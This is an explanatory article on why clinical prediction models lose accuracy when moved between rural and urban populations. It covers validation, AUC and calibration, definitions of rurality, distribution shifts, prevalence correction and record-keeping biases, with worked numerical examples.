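# Moving clinical prediction models between rural and urban populations: why performance can drop across care settings

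## What does it mean for a clinical model to generalise, and how is that measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses information about a patient to estimate a risk. This may be the risk that a patient with chest pain has a clot in the lung now, or that a patient will die within 30 days. Doctors use such estimates to decide whom to test, treat or refer. Researchers build each model from the records of one group of people, the development population, but others may want to use it on a different group, the target population. A city hospital may adopt a model built in a rural district. The reverse is probably more common, at least in the United States, where medical AI has so far mainly affected care at urban and academic centres (Brown and Davis, 2025, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*). In either case, the hospital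 needs to know whether the model's estimates will be accurate for its own patients.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few are in routine use. They think one reason is that developers often fail to test a model fairly in the populations and clinics it is meant for.

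### A risk equation

Many models are regression equations. For an event that either happens or does not, the usual form is logistic regression, which works in two steps. The first adds up a score from the patient's predictors (x₁, x₂ and so on), each multiplied by a weight:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The second turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = exp(score) / (1 + exp(score))

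The score is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The intercept b₀ sets the risk for a patient whose predictors are all zero.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It has eight predictors, and its weights come from 2,188 patients in the western United States, of whom 135 died. A 60-year-old man with no complications and the typical changes in four leads of the electrocardiogram has a score of about −4.40, which corresponds to a risk of 1.2%. Low blood pressure adds 1.39 to his score and raises the risk to 4.7%. A racing heart adds another 0.65, raising the risk to 8.6%. Oddly, the equation gives patients with high blood pressure a slightly lower risk than patients without it. The weights describe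 patterns in one set of records, and those patterns may not reflect causes or hold elsewhere. Random forests and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation, but they depend on their development data in the same way.

### Testing at home and testing away

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the development data, mainly to detect overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its development data. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with data from CRASH-2, a trial with about 20,000 injured patients. They built models on samples of various sizes, using four real predictors and ten noise variables, then tested each model on the same data used to build it. In small samples, the AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815.

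Better methods include cross-validation, in which developers hold back each portion of the data in turn, build a model on the rest, and test it on the held-back portion, and bootstrapping, in which they rebuild the model on repeated random redraws of the patients. Many developers instead split the data at random into a building set and a test set, and call the two independent. Collins and colleagues object that the sets aren't independent, because both come from one source, and that splitting wastes data. More fundamentally, none of these methods can show a city hospital how well a model built in rural clinics would perform there, because they test it only on patients from the same clinics.

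External validation tests whether a model generalises. Researchers apply the published model, without refitting its weights, to patients from another place, time or care setting and compare the predicted risks with what happened. Riley and colleagues argue that the new data should resemble the intended use, with similar patients and with predictors measured as the clinic will measure them. They caution against relying on data such as UK Biobank, a large research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69 and so cannot show how well a model will perform in younger or older people. Brown and Davis searched for studies of AI in rural American health care from 2010 to April 2025 and found 14 that dealt with predictive models, one of which tested its model in a different place.

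*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes generalisability, where the target population contains the development population, from transportability, where the two are separate. Its example is a heart disease model built on patients admitted to Manchester hospitals. Using the model in all UK hospitals involves generalisability, because Manchester's patients are among the UK's, while using it on people who visit a general practitioner involves transportability. Riley and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between transportability, meaning performance in a different population or setting, and reproducibility, meaning performance in a similar one. Moving a model from a rural area to a city, or the reverse, counts as transport under both definitions.

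About one in five Americans lives in a rural area, by the US Census Bureau's definition, so a nationally representative test sample consists mostly of urban residents. A model built in cities could perform well on average in that sample but badly for rural patients, and only a test on rural patients alone would reveal the problem.

Even a model that performs well in its intended setting may not do so elsewhere or later, because performance varies between populations and over time. Collins and colleagues conclude that a model "can never be proven to be always valid". They dislike the phrase "validated model" because it suggests approval when it may mean only that someone tested the model.

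### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination, one of two fairly separate aspects of a model's performance, is its ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Suppose two patients with the event had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three without it had 20%, 8% and 5%, giving six pairs to compare. The model orders every pair correctly except 12% and 20%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC also depends on how varied the patients are, because age can't help to tell patients apart in a clinic where everyone is about 70.

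Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the event. To summarise the match, statisticians fit a small regression to the new data with the model's own score as the only predictor:

observed log odds = a + b × score

The calibration slope is b, and ideally equals 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if a model predicts 2% for one group and 40% for another, but the observed rates are 4% and 25%, the slope is about 0.6. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and ideally equals 0. An intercept of −0.69 means the true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted 20% should have been about 11%.

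Good ranking does not protect against bad calibration. Imagine 1,000 patients in a hospital that has just imported a model, and let the model give every one of them twice the true risk:

| Group | Patients | Patients with the event | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10 | 2% | 4% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |

The model doubles every patient's true risk, so it predicts 200 events where 100 occur. Its AUC is 0.79, counting ties as half, which is the same as if it gave the true risks, because doubling every risk doesn't change the order of the patients. Either the calibration intercept, about −1.05, or the slope, about 0.8, would show this error, but a report that gave only the AUC would hide it.

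The fault matters once the hospital acts on the numbers. Say that it calls in everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more. With the true risks it would flag only the high group. Three measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves alone: 760 of 900, or 84%.
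- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event: 60 of 200, or 30%.

Doubling the predicted risks also puts the middle group above the threshold. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity drops to 54% and positive predictive value to 18%. The hospital now has to call in 500 people instead of 200.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. Suppose sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 84%, but only 20 people in 1,000 have the event. The model flags 12 of them, along with roughly 150 people who do not have the event, so the positive predictive value is about 7%.

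Riley and colleagues give sensitivity and specificity little weight because both require a cut-off, whereas the model outputs a risk. When a decision depends on a cut-off, they recommend net benefit, which is the number of true positives per patient minus the number of false positives per patient multiplied by the odds at the cut-off (here 15 to 85). In the invented hospital, the net benefit is 0.035 with the true risks and 0.018 with the doubled risks, so the calibration error alone roughly halves the net benefit.

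Two validations show why a single performance measure is not enough. Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on the other 38,642 patients from the trial used to develop it. The AUC was 0.81, and there were 1.01 times as many deaths as predicted. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and the model overestimated risk when it predicted more than about 20%. They doubt that this would do much harm, since doctors would treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients alike, and the predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where the prediction is more likely to affect treatment. A second model, which predicts the return of breast cancer within five years, was developed on Dutch data and tested on 686 patients in a German study. Its slope of 1.10 looked fine, but there were 27% more recurrences than predicted. Riley and colleagues therefore advise reporting all the calibration measures together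 with a smoothed curve of observed against predicted risk.

When a model performs poorly in new data, the problem is more likely to be calibration than ranking, according to Collins and colleagues. Poor calibration is also easier to fix, because a hospital can often recalibrate the model by adjusting its predicted risks to local data, without needing a new model.

### Which patients count as rural

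To test a model across rural and urban populations, researchers must first decide who counts as rural, and official definitions differ. Rural Health Information Hub's *What is Rural?* compares the three most widely used in the United States. Their rural population figures differ partly because the Census Bureau's uses 2020 census data, while the other two use 2010 data.

| Definition | Unit | What counts as rural | Rural population |
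|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Census blocks | Everything outside urban areas | 66.6 million (19.9%) |
| Office of Management and Budget | Counties | Nonmetropolitan counties | 46.3 million (15.0%) |
| Rural-Urban Commuting Area (RUCA) codes | Census tracts | Codes 4 and above | 51.1 million (16.6%) |

Health researchers often use a finer county scale, the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*. Codes 1 to 3 divide metropolitan counties by the size of their metropolitan area, and codes 4 to 9 divide the rest by how urbanised they are and whether they border a metropolitan area. The Southern Rural Development Center's *USDA ERS Releases Updated Rural-Urban Continuum Codes for U.S. Counties* (2024) lists code 9 as counties with an urban population below 5,000 and no adjacent metropolitan area. Researchers commonly call codes 4 to 9 rural, a group that includes about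 43 million people and 61% of counties. The 2023 edition raised the minimum population for an urban settlement from 2,500 to 5,000, so studies using the 2013 and 2023 codes may classify the same county differently.

Counties are also a coarse unit for separating urban from rural residents. Most counties, metropolitan or not, contain both, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*. The RUCA codes classify smaller areas, census tracts, from 1 to 10 by where most commuters go. USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Commuting Area Codes* shows tracts with code 10, the most rural, inside the official metropolitan area of Minneapolis–St Paul. A study that classifies people by county would count the residents of those tracts as urban.

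The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, uses its own definition of rural to decide which places may receive rural health grants. An area qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria. HRSA's *Inclusion of Terrain Factors in the Definition of Rural Area* (2024) added the fifth, which covers large tracts with very rugged roads on the edges of metropolitan areas. This added about 305,000 people to the 60.8 million already counted as rural. Some researchers use population density instead. Brown and Davis fell back on a limit of 500 people per square mile when a study was described as rural without adequate justification.

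Definitions of "rural" also differ between countries. Australia's *Modified Monash Model* (Australian Department of Health, 2025) grades places from MM 1 (metropolitan) to MM 7 (very remote) by remoteness, town size and road distance between towns. A study that compares only rural and urban areas has to classify regional centres such as Ballarat (MM 2) as one or the other. The Degree of Urbanisation is a common standard for comparing countries. As the OECD words it, a city has at least 50,000 people living in adjoining square kilometres, each with at least 1,500 inhabitants. Under that standard, 81% of the world's people live in cities and towns, compared with 58% in urban areas under national definitions. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) attributes the difference to places that the standard classifies as towns but governments classify as rural, especially in Central and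 Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A "rural" validation study in India and one in Montana may therefore cover very different kinds of settlement.

Even once "rural" is defined, rural residents, rural hospitals and rural data sources are different things. *Rural Hospital Bypass by Patients With Commercial Health Insurance* covers about 2.17 million hospital stays by rural Americans. Patients bypassed the closest hospital in 66.6% of these stays, and in 56.8% they also bypassed every rural hospital within 30 miles. All the patients had commercial insurance, so the figures may not hold for older or uninsured people. But they show that testing a model on a rural hospital's records can miss a large share of the rural residents nearby, and that an urban hospital's records may include many rural residents.

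Data sources can also make it hard to tell which patients are rural. In the studies that Brown and Davis reviewed, one of the most common reasons for labelling data "rural" was that they came from a federally qualified health center, a type of clinic that serves disadvantaged communities and can also be in a city. Large multi-hospital databases may give only a hospital's size or the first three digits of its ZIP code. Both describe the hospital rather than where the patient lives, and a three-digit ZIP area can include a city and the farmland around it.

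## What kinds of difference between populations can make a model fail?

A model built in a city may fail in a rural district because the patients there are older, the disease is rarer, the same symptoms carry a different risk, or the clinics record data differently. These causes damage different aspects of performance. To separate them, statisticians start from the joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is a patient's predictor values and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. P(X,Y) is the share of patients with each combination of X and Y, such as 70-year-old smokers who have a heart attack within ten years. Any difference in P(X,Y) between the development and target populations is a distribution shift.

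The joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The bar means "given". P(X) is the case mix, and P(Y|X) is the risk at given predictor values, which a prediction model estimates. P(Y) is the prevalence, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of predictor values among patients with the event and among those without it.

### Four shifts

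| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | How common each kind of patient is | The risk at given predictor values | Covariate shift, feature shift |
| Prevalence | How common the outcome is | What patients with and without it look like | Label shift, prior probability shift |
| Conditional | The risk at given predictor values | Sometimes the case mix | Concept shift |
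| Measurement | How clinics define, measure or record predictors or outcomes | The patients themselves | Acquisition shift |

Hypothetical examples show how these shifts differ. If a rural district has more people over 75 than the city, but a 76-year-old has the same risk as a similar 76-year-old in the city, only the case mix has shifted. If Lyme disease is three times as common among feverish patients in the district, but causes the same rash and fever as in the city, the shift is in prevalence. The shift is conditional if a rural heart attack patient has a higher risk of death than an urban patient with the same age, blood pressure and electrocardiogram, because the rural patient lives two hours further from a hospital that can reopen the artery. A model that leaves out travel time would give both patients the same risk. If a city clinic weighs its patients while a rural telephone service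 asks patients what they weigh, the shift is in measurement.

Conditional shifts usually come from something the model leaves out. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two sources: differences in standards of care and in unrecorded risk factors such as gene mutations. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects published examples, including an American model that overestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease in a more recent group of patients, possibly because they ate different amounts of salt and trans fats than the people studied decades earlier.

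They also describe a measurement shift in a prostate cancer model. The model came from a trial that asked every participant about family history, and such protocols tend to count even a mild cancer in an elderly distant relative. Doctors in ordinary clinics tend to record family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinic data than in trial data, so the model gives it too little weight in the clinic.

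Outcomes have the same problem. In *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review, the middle half of the sensitivity estimates ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%. If 10% of people in each of two districts had a disease, and neither district recorded any false diagnoses, records with those two sensitivities would show prevalences of 4.4% and 9.1%. The disease would appear about half as common in one district only because of how it was recorded. A change in what clinicians record, and when, can also imitate two other shifts at once. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that it alters both the distribution of the recorded predictors and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients are the same.

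Authors use all these labels inconsistently. In *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), "label shift" is another name for prior probability shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in the outcome's distribution while the predictors' distribution stays the same. But if more patients have the event and the predictors' distribution hasn't changed, the risk must have risen at some predictor values, so this is a conditional shift. "Case mix" is used even more loosely. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), Butler, Riley and colleagues use it for changes in prevalence, severity and patients' other illnesses.

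Butler and colleagues think that these shifts occur together more often than not in health care. An unrecorded factor that affects both predictors and outcome, such as poverty, can change P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) at once if it is more common in one place than in another. The pure shifts are still worth studying separately because each has a predictable effect on performance.

### How case mix alone can lower the AUC

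Imagine two hospitals with 600 patients each, and a perfect model that gives every patient the true risk, which is 5%, 20% or 50%.

| True and predicted risk | Hospital A: patients | Hospital A: events | Hospital B: patients | Hospital B: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 60 | 3 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 480 | 96 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

Hospital A has 150 patients with the event and 450 without it, which makes 67,500 pairs. The patient with the event has the higher predicted risk in 42,600 pairs, and the two are tied in 18,300. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.77. In Hospital B, 80% of the patients are in the middle group, so 62% of the pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.62. The model is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. Refitting it to the same predictors could not improve it for Hospital B, because the patients there are harder to tell apart.

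Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, gives a general formula for the AUC of a perfectly calibrated model, which depends only on how the risks are distributed. If they are spread evenly between a and b, with mean m, it reduces to:

AUC = 1/2 + (b − a) / (12 × m × (1 − m))

When patients' risks are spread between 0% and 40%, the AUC is 0.71. Narrowing the range to between 10% and 30% keeps the mean at 20% but lowers the AUC to 0.60. The AUC also depends on the mean. In Stern's comparison, it is 0.668 for risks between 0% and 2% and 0.507 for risks between 49% and 51%. Both ranges are equally wide, but a patient at 2% has many times the risk of a patient near zero, while patients at 49% and 51% have almost the same risk.

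The same fall in AUC can have different causes. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, start with a correct model that has one predictor and an AUC of 0.740. When they halve the spread of the predictor in the target population, the AUC drops to 0.641, though every predicted risk is still correct. When they restore the spread and halve the predictor's true effect instead, the AUC is again 0.641, but the predictions are now much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5. Making both changes lowers the AUC to 0.584. A rural hospital that knew only that the AUC was 0.641 could not tell whether it had a narrower range of patients or a faulty model. Comparing the spread of the model's scores in the two populations, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests, would help it tell.

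### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A pure prevalence shift has a simple remedy, which follows from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)]

The left side is the patient's odds of having the condition. The first bracket on the right is the odds corresponding to the prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's predictor values are among people with the condition than among people without it. A prevalence shift leaves P(X|Y) alone, so the likelihood ratio is the same in both populations and only the first bracket changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

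new log odds = old log odds + (log odds of new prevalence − log odds of old prevalence)

Suppose a rural clinic where 6% of the patients tested have a disease wants to use a diagnostic model from a city hospital where 12% have it. The log odds are −2.75 for 6% and −1.99 for 12%, so the clinic subtracts 0.76 from every patient's predicted log odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.47. A predicted risk of 30% (odds of 0.43) becomes about 17% (odds of 0.20). In a logistic regression, only the intercept b₀ changes. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does too.

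The positive predictive value does fall when a disease is rarer. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it would be 35% at the city hospital and 20% at the clinic, so four out of five patients the clinic called back would not have the disease.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tried this kind of correction on neural networks for 30 medical imaging tasks. They tuned the networks' outputs on validation images, then tested them on sets in which the most common diagnosis was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, but the AUC was unaffected. Recalibrating with the new prevalences kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the estimated prevalences were slightly wrong, and required no labelled images from the new setting. Of 53 published studies that used the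 same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. The experiment's design favours the correction, because Godau and colleagues created the shift by drawing different proportions from the same pool of images. A sick patient's scan looked the same before and after the shift, which may not be true of two real hospitals.

### When the correction is wrong

The correction assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in both places. If patients have the same predictor values as before but better treatment has lowered everyone's odds of the event by the same factor, P(X|Y) changes (a conditional shift) and the formula corrects too little. Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, give an example with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, whose true risks are 10% and 50% but whose predicted risks are 14.3%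 and 60%. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2/3 would give the true risk for both groups. A hospital that knew only the average predicted risk (37.1%) and the average observed risk (30%) would calculate a factor of 0.725, because the odds of an average risk are not the average of the odds. Its corrected risks would be 10.8% and 52.1%.

The error grows as the predicted risks become more spread out, so it is largest for models that discriminate well. In a test of a model for flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the correct factor was 0.358 and the simple method gave 0.403. These errors are modest, and a hospital with its own outcome data can avoid them by estimating the new intercept from individual patients.

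Changes in the predictors' effects are harder to correct, because no single factor can fix them. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* includes a model of deaths from pneumonia among children in hospital. The death rate was 3.2% in the development data, 8.1% in the data used to update the model and 9.6% in the data used to test it. Recalibrated models in the study still fell short, which the researchers attributed to differences in how the predictors related to death. Even in image analysis, where the assumption is most plausible, *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting for prevalence does not always help.

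The correction can also make an accurate model wrong, so a hospital needs to know why its prevalence differs before deciding whether to correct. In the earlier example, the model was perfect and 25% of Hospital A's patients had the event. Suppose Hospital C has 60% of its patients in the 5% risk group, 30% in the 20% group and 10% in the 50% group. Its prevalence is 14%, lower only because it has fewer high-risk patients, and the model's predictions are still correct. Correcting for the lower prevalence would change them to about 2.5%, 11% and 33%. The model would then predict about 8 events per 100 patients, when 14 occur.

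### Why the direction of cause and effect matters

Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and high cholesterol, while diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, such as pneumonia from a fever. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that whether a model predicts from causes or from effects determines which measures of its performance stay the same across populations. He assumes that populations differ in how common the causes are, but that the causes produce their effects in the same way everywhere.

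In a prognostic model, the predictors cause the outcome. If only the predictors differ between rural and urban populations, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Calibration compares predicted risks with P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, while the AUC changes, as it did in Hospital B. In a diagnostic model, the disease causes the predictors. If only the frequency of the disease differs, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. Sensitivity is calculated only among people with the disease and specificity only among people without it, so both stay the same, as does the AUC. Calibration does change, and the prevalence correction is the right remedy in this case.

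| What the model predicts from | What differs between populations | Stays fixed | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome | The predictors | Calibration | AUC, sensitivity, specificity |
| Effects of the disease | The prevalence | AUC, sensitivity, specificity | Calibration, positive predictive value |
| Signs that share a cause with the outcome | The shared cause | Neither, in general | Both |

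The last row covers cases like yellow fingers, which can help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking is more common in one place than in another, both the AUC and the calibration may change.

To check the theory against real models, van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models and compared each model's original AUC with its AUC in later external validations. The theory predicts that AUC should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and the variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and they accounted for just 16 of the 1,170 validations. The registry had no usable figures on calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the theory's predictions about it.

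Many models use both causes and effects of the disease as predictors. A model for diagnosing pneumonia may use age, which affects the chance of catching it, and temperature, which the illness raises. Neither row of the table applies exactly to such a model. Developers who want one measure to stay stable could use only causes or only effects, as van Amsterdam suggests, but they might lose useful information.

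If a city model's AUC and calibration are both unchanged in a rural clinic, the reason may simply be that the clinic's patients resemble the city's. A diagnostic model has passed a harder test if its AUC holds steady while its calibration changes, because the populations did differ and the model still ranked patients equally well.

### Do sensitivity and specificity carry over?

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that sensitivity and specificity may vary with prevalence, but calls them "inherently stable" for practical purposes. Medical teaching often treats them as properties of the test itself. If they were stable, a rural hospital would need only its own prevalence to interpret a positive result.

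Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, test this assumption with the sufficient-component-cause model, in which an event happens whenever every cause in at least one sufficient set is present. They reduce the problem to a yes-or-no marker, T, and two hidden causes, U and V. T might be a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer. V stands for alternative causes that can take the place of T, and U for whatever else every case requires. The event happens if a person has U and also has T or V. People with the marker but without U are false positives, and people without the marker who have both U and V are false negatives.

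If the three causes occur independently, the risk for someone with the marker is just the frequency of U. The risk for someone without it is the frequency of U times that of V. Sensitivity works out as:

sensitivity = P(T) / [P(T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(V)]

A marker's sensitivity depends on how common the alternative causes of the event are. Suppose the marker is smoking, the event is chronic lung disease and the alternative cause is smoke from wood stoves. A quarter of people smoke in both the city and a rural district, but wood smoke affects a quarter of people in the city and half in the district. The sensitivity of smoking as a marker is 57% in the city but 40% in the district, even though smoking is equally harmful in both. For sensitivity to stay the same, exposure to wood smoke would have to rise in proportion to the odds of smoking, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The condition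 for specificity to stay the same is more complicated.

The alternative, carrying over the predicted risks themselves, also requires the strong assumption that U and V are equally common in both places. The authors compare the methods in an example where T, U and V are all more common in the target population and the prevalence rises from 47% to 62%.

| | Risk with the marker | Risk without the marker |
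|---|---|---|
| Development population | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Target population, true values | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Estimate that keeps the old risks | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Estimate that keeps sensitivity and specificity | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Estimate that shifts the odds of all three causes equally | 82.9% | 51.1% |

Keeping the old risks does badly for people without the marker. In simulations with 10,000 pairs of populations for each scenario, no method was always best. Keeping the old risks worked perfectly when only the marker's frequency changed. When the causes tended to rise and fall together, keeping sensitivity and specificity lost less information, and shifting all three causes equally did better still. The authors think such correlation is common, but nobody has yet shown that their new method improves predictions for real patients. Their argument is strongest as a warning about models such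 as QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk with up to 22 predictors. They doubt that every other cause, including lifestyle, environment and access to preventive care, is the same wherever doctors might want to use it.

This argument concerns prognosis, where the causal theory also predicts that sensitivity and specificity will change. They should be more stable for diagnostic tests, but they still depend on how many borderline cases a clinic sees. Disease is often a matter of degree, and tests misclassify people near the borderline more often than people who are clearly ill or clearly well. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed among hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in primary care, where disease is rarer and milder.

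They give an invented example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's, even though the doctor has used the right prevalence both times. A rural clinic that took its figures from a city referral hospital could misjudge its patients' risk in the same way, even after correcting for prevalence.

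### Why an imperfect model suffers from case mix alone

The finding that a prognostic model stays calibrated when case mix changes holds only if the model gives the right risk for every kind of patient, and few models do. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, consider the case where the true relationship between predictors and outcome is the same in both populations but the model's equation has the wrong shape. Fitting such an equation gives the best compromise for the patients in the data, which may not suit a different mix of patients.

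Suppose that the true risk of death is 4% at age 50, 6% at 60, 9% at 70 and 20% at 80, in both the city and the country. A developer in the city, where very few patients are over 75, fits a logistic regression with a single coefficient for age. The model fits the risks up to 70 closely, but it extends the same trend to age 80 and predicts a risk of about 13%. Validation in the city would barely detect this error because so few patients there are that old. A rural clinic where a third of patients are around 80 would see far more deaths than predicted, even though the risk at each age is the same as in the city. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like age in this example a "prediction error modifier", because the size of the model's error depends on it. They show that developers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to development patients who resemble the target population.

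Overfitting causes a similar problem. If a city's development data include 12 farmers, 4 of whom happened to have the event, the model may give farming a large weight. That would inflate the predicted risk of very few people in the city, but of many more in a district where 30% of patients are farmers.

Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of patients who are missing from the development data. Both van Amsterdam's calibration result and the method of Steingrimsson and colleagues require that every kind of patient in the target population could also have appeared in the development population. If the city hospital sent everyone over 85 to a separate geriatric unit, its data include no 90-year-olds, and the model can predict risk for a 90-year-old in a rural clinic only by extrapolating from younger patients.

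## How does access to care change what medical records contain?

A clinic's records cover only the people who reach it, and only what its staff find out about them. Distance, cost, insurance and staff shortages affect both, so they can change the data used to develop a model even where the disease is the same.

### Before the first visit

A 68-year-old woman who has begun to get short of breath on the stairs because of early heart failure might live on a farm 90 minutes from the nearest hospital. *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care* groups reasons for putting off care as financial, psychosocial, or related to travel or work, and she could have all three kinds. She may also live far from a cardiologist. According to figures that Steinzor quotes in *Urban Hospital Care Linked to Better HFrEF Outcomes for Rural Patients* (2026), 46.3% of US counties, and 86.2% of rural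 ones, have no practising cardiologist.

If a rural woman with symptoms of heart failure waits a year to see a doctor, her records for that year show no sign of the illness. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, a review, cites evidence that illnesses reported by people who delayed care or struggled with its cost were often missing from their records. By the time she is diagnosed, she is sicker than a city patient who saw a doctor at the first symptom, yet both records show a new diagnosis of heart failure. Without good measures of severity, a model trained on city patients will underestimate her risk, and a model trained on rural patients will overestimate the city patient's.

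City residents can also have poor access to care. The Gilmer Mirror's *Urban, rural hospitals closing at similar rates, study finds* (2026) describes Harvard research in which urban hospitals closed about as often as rural ones. The hospitals that closed were more likely to have served areas with high poverty and few transport options.

Poor access can also make sick people look well in their records. In southeastern Minnesota, rural patients with heart failure had an 18% higher rate of death than urban patients, but an 11% lower rate of emergency visits and a 22% lower rate of hospital admission, according to Healio's *Rural residence tied to increased mortality in HF* (2021). The researchers thought difficulty in reaching care might explain the lower rate of visits. A model could correctly predict a low risk of admission for these patients, but a clinic that used it to find its sickest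 patients would overlook some of them.

### When having a test is a warning sign

Suppose the woman does see a doctor, who orders a blood test for heart failure. Doctors mostly test people they are worried about, so the order provides information about her health even before the result comes back. Statisticians call this informative presence, meaning that the existence of an entry in the record provides information about the patient, whatever the entry's value.

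How much we can learn from a doctor's decision to order a test depends on how easy the test is to get. In the invented example below, two clinics each see 1,000 breathless patients, 100 of whom have heart failure. The city clinic has its own analyser, so its doctors test freely. The rural clinic has to send samples away, so its doctors test only the patients who worry them most.

| Clinic | Patients tested | Heart failure among the tested | Heart failure among the untested |
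|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 90 (18%) | 10 (2%) |
| Rural | 150 | 75 (50%) | 25 (3%) |

Suppose a model's only predictor is whether the patient had the test. If it were developed in the rural clinic, it would predict about 265 cases in the city, and if it were developed in the city, it would predict 44 in the rural clinic. Each place actually has 100 cases. Developers sometimes include such a predictor on purpose, but they can also introduce it by accident if they replace missing results with normal values, which makes untested patients look healthy.

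Recorded diagnoses also depend on access to care, because each visit to a doctor is another chance to be diagnosed. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues examined the records of 454,612 New Yorkers aged 18 to 44. Fewer than half had received a blood sugar test, but researchers using such records usually assume that a person without a diabetes code does not have diabetes. In these records, the odds of diabetes were 3.01 times as high for people with asthma as for people without it, compared with 1.23 times in a national telephone survey.

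A logistic regression uses the logarithm of this ratio as its weight, so asthma would have a weight of 1.10 in a model built on the records and 0.21 in one built on the survey. Adjusting for each patient's number of visits lowered the ratio in the records to 1.42, which suggests that much of the excess came from how often patients saw doctors. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference between the populations, since the survey covered the whole country and the records covered one hospital system.

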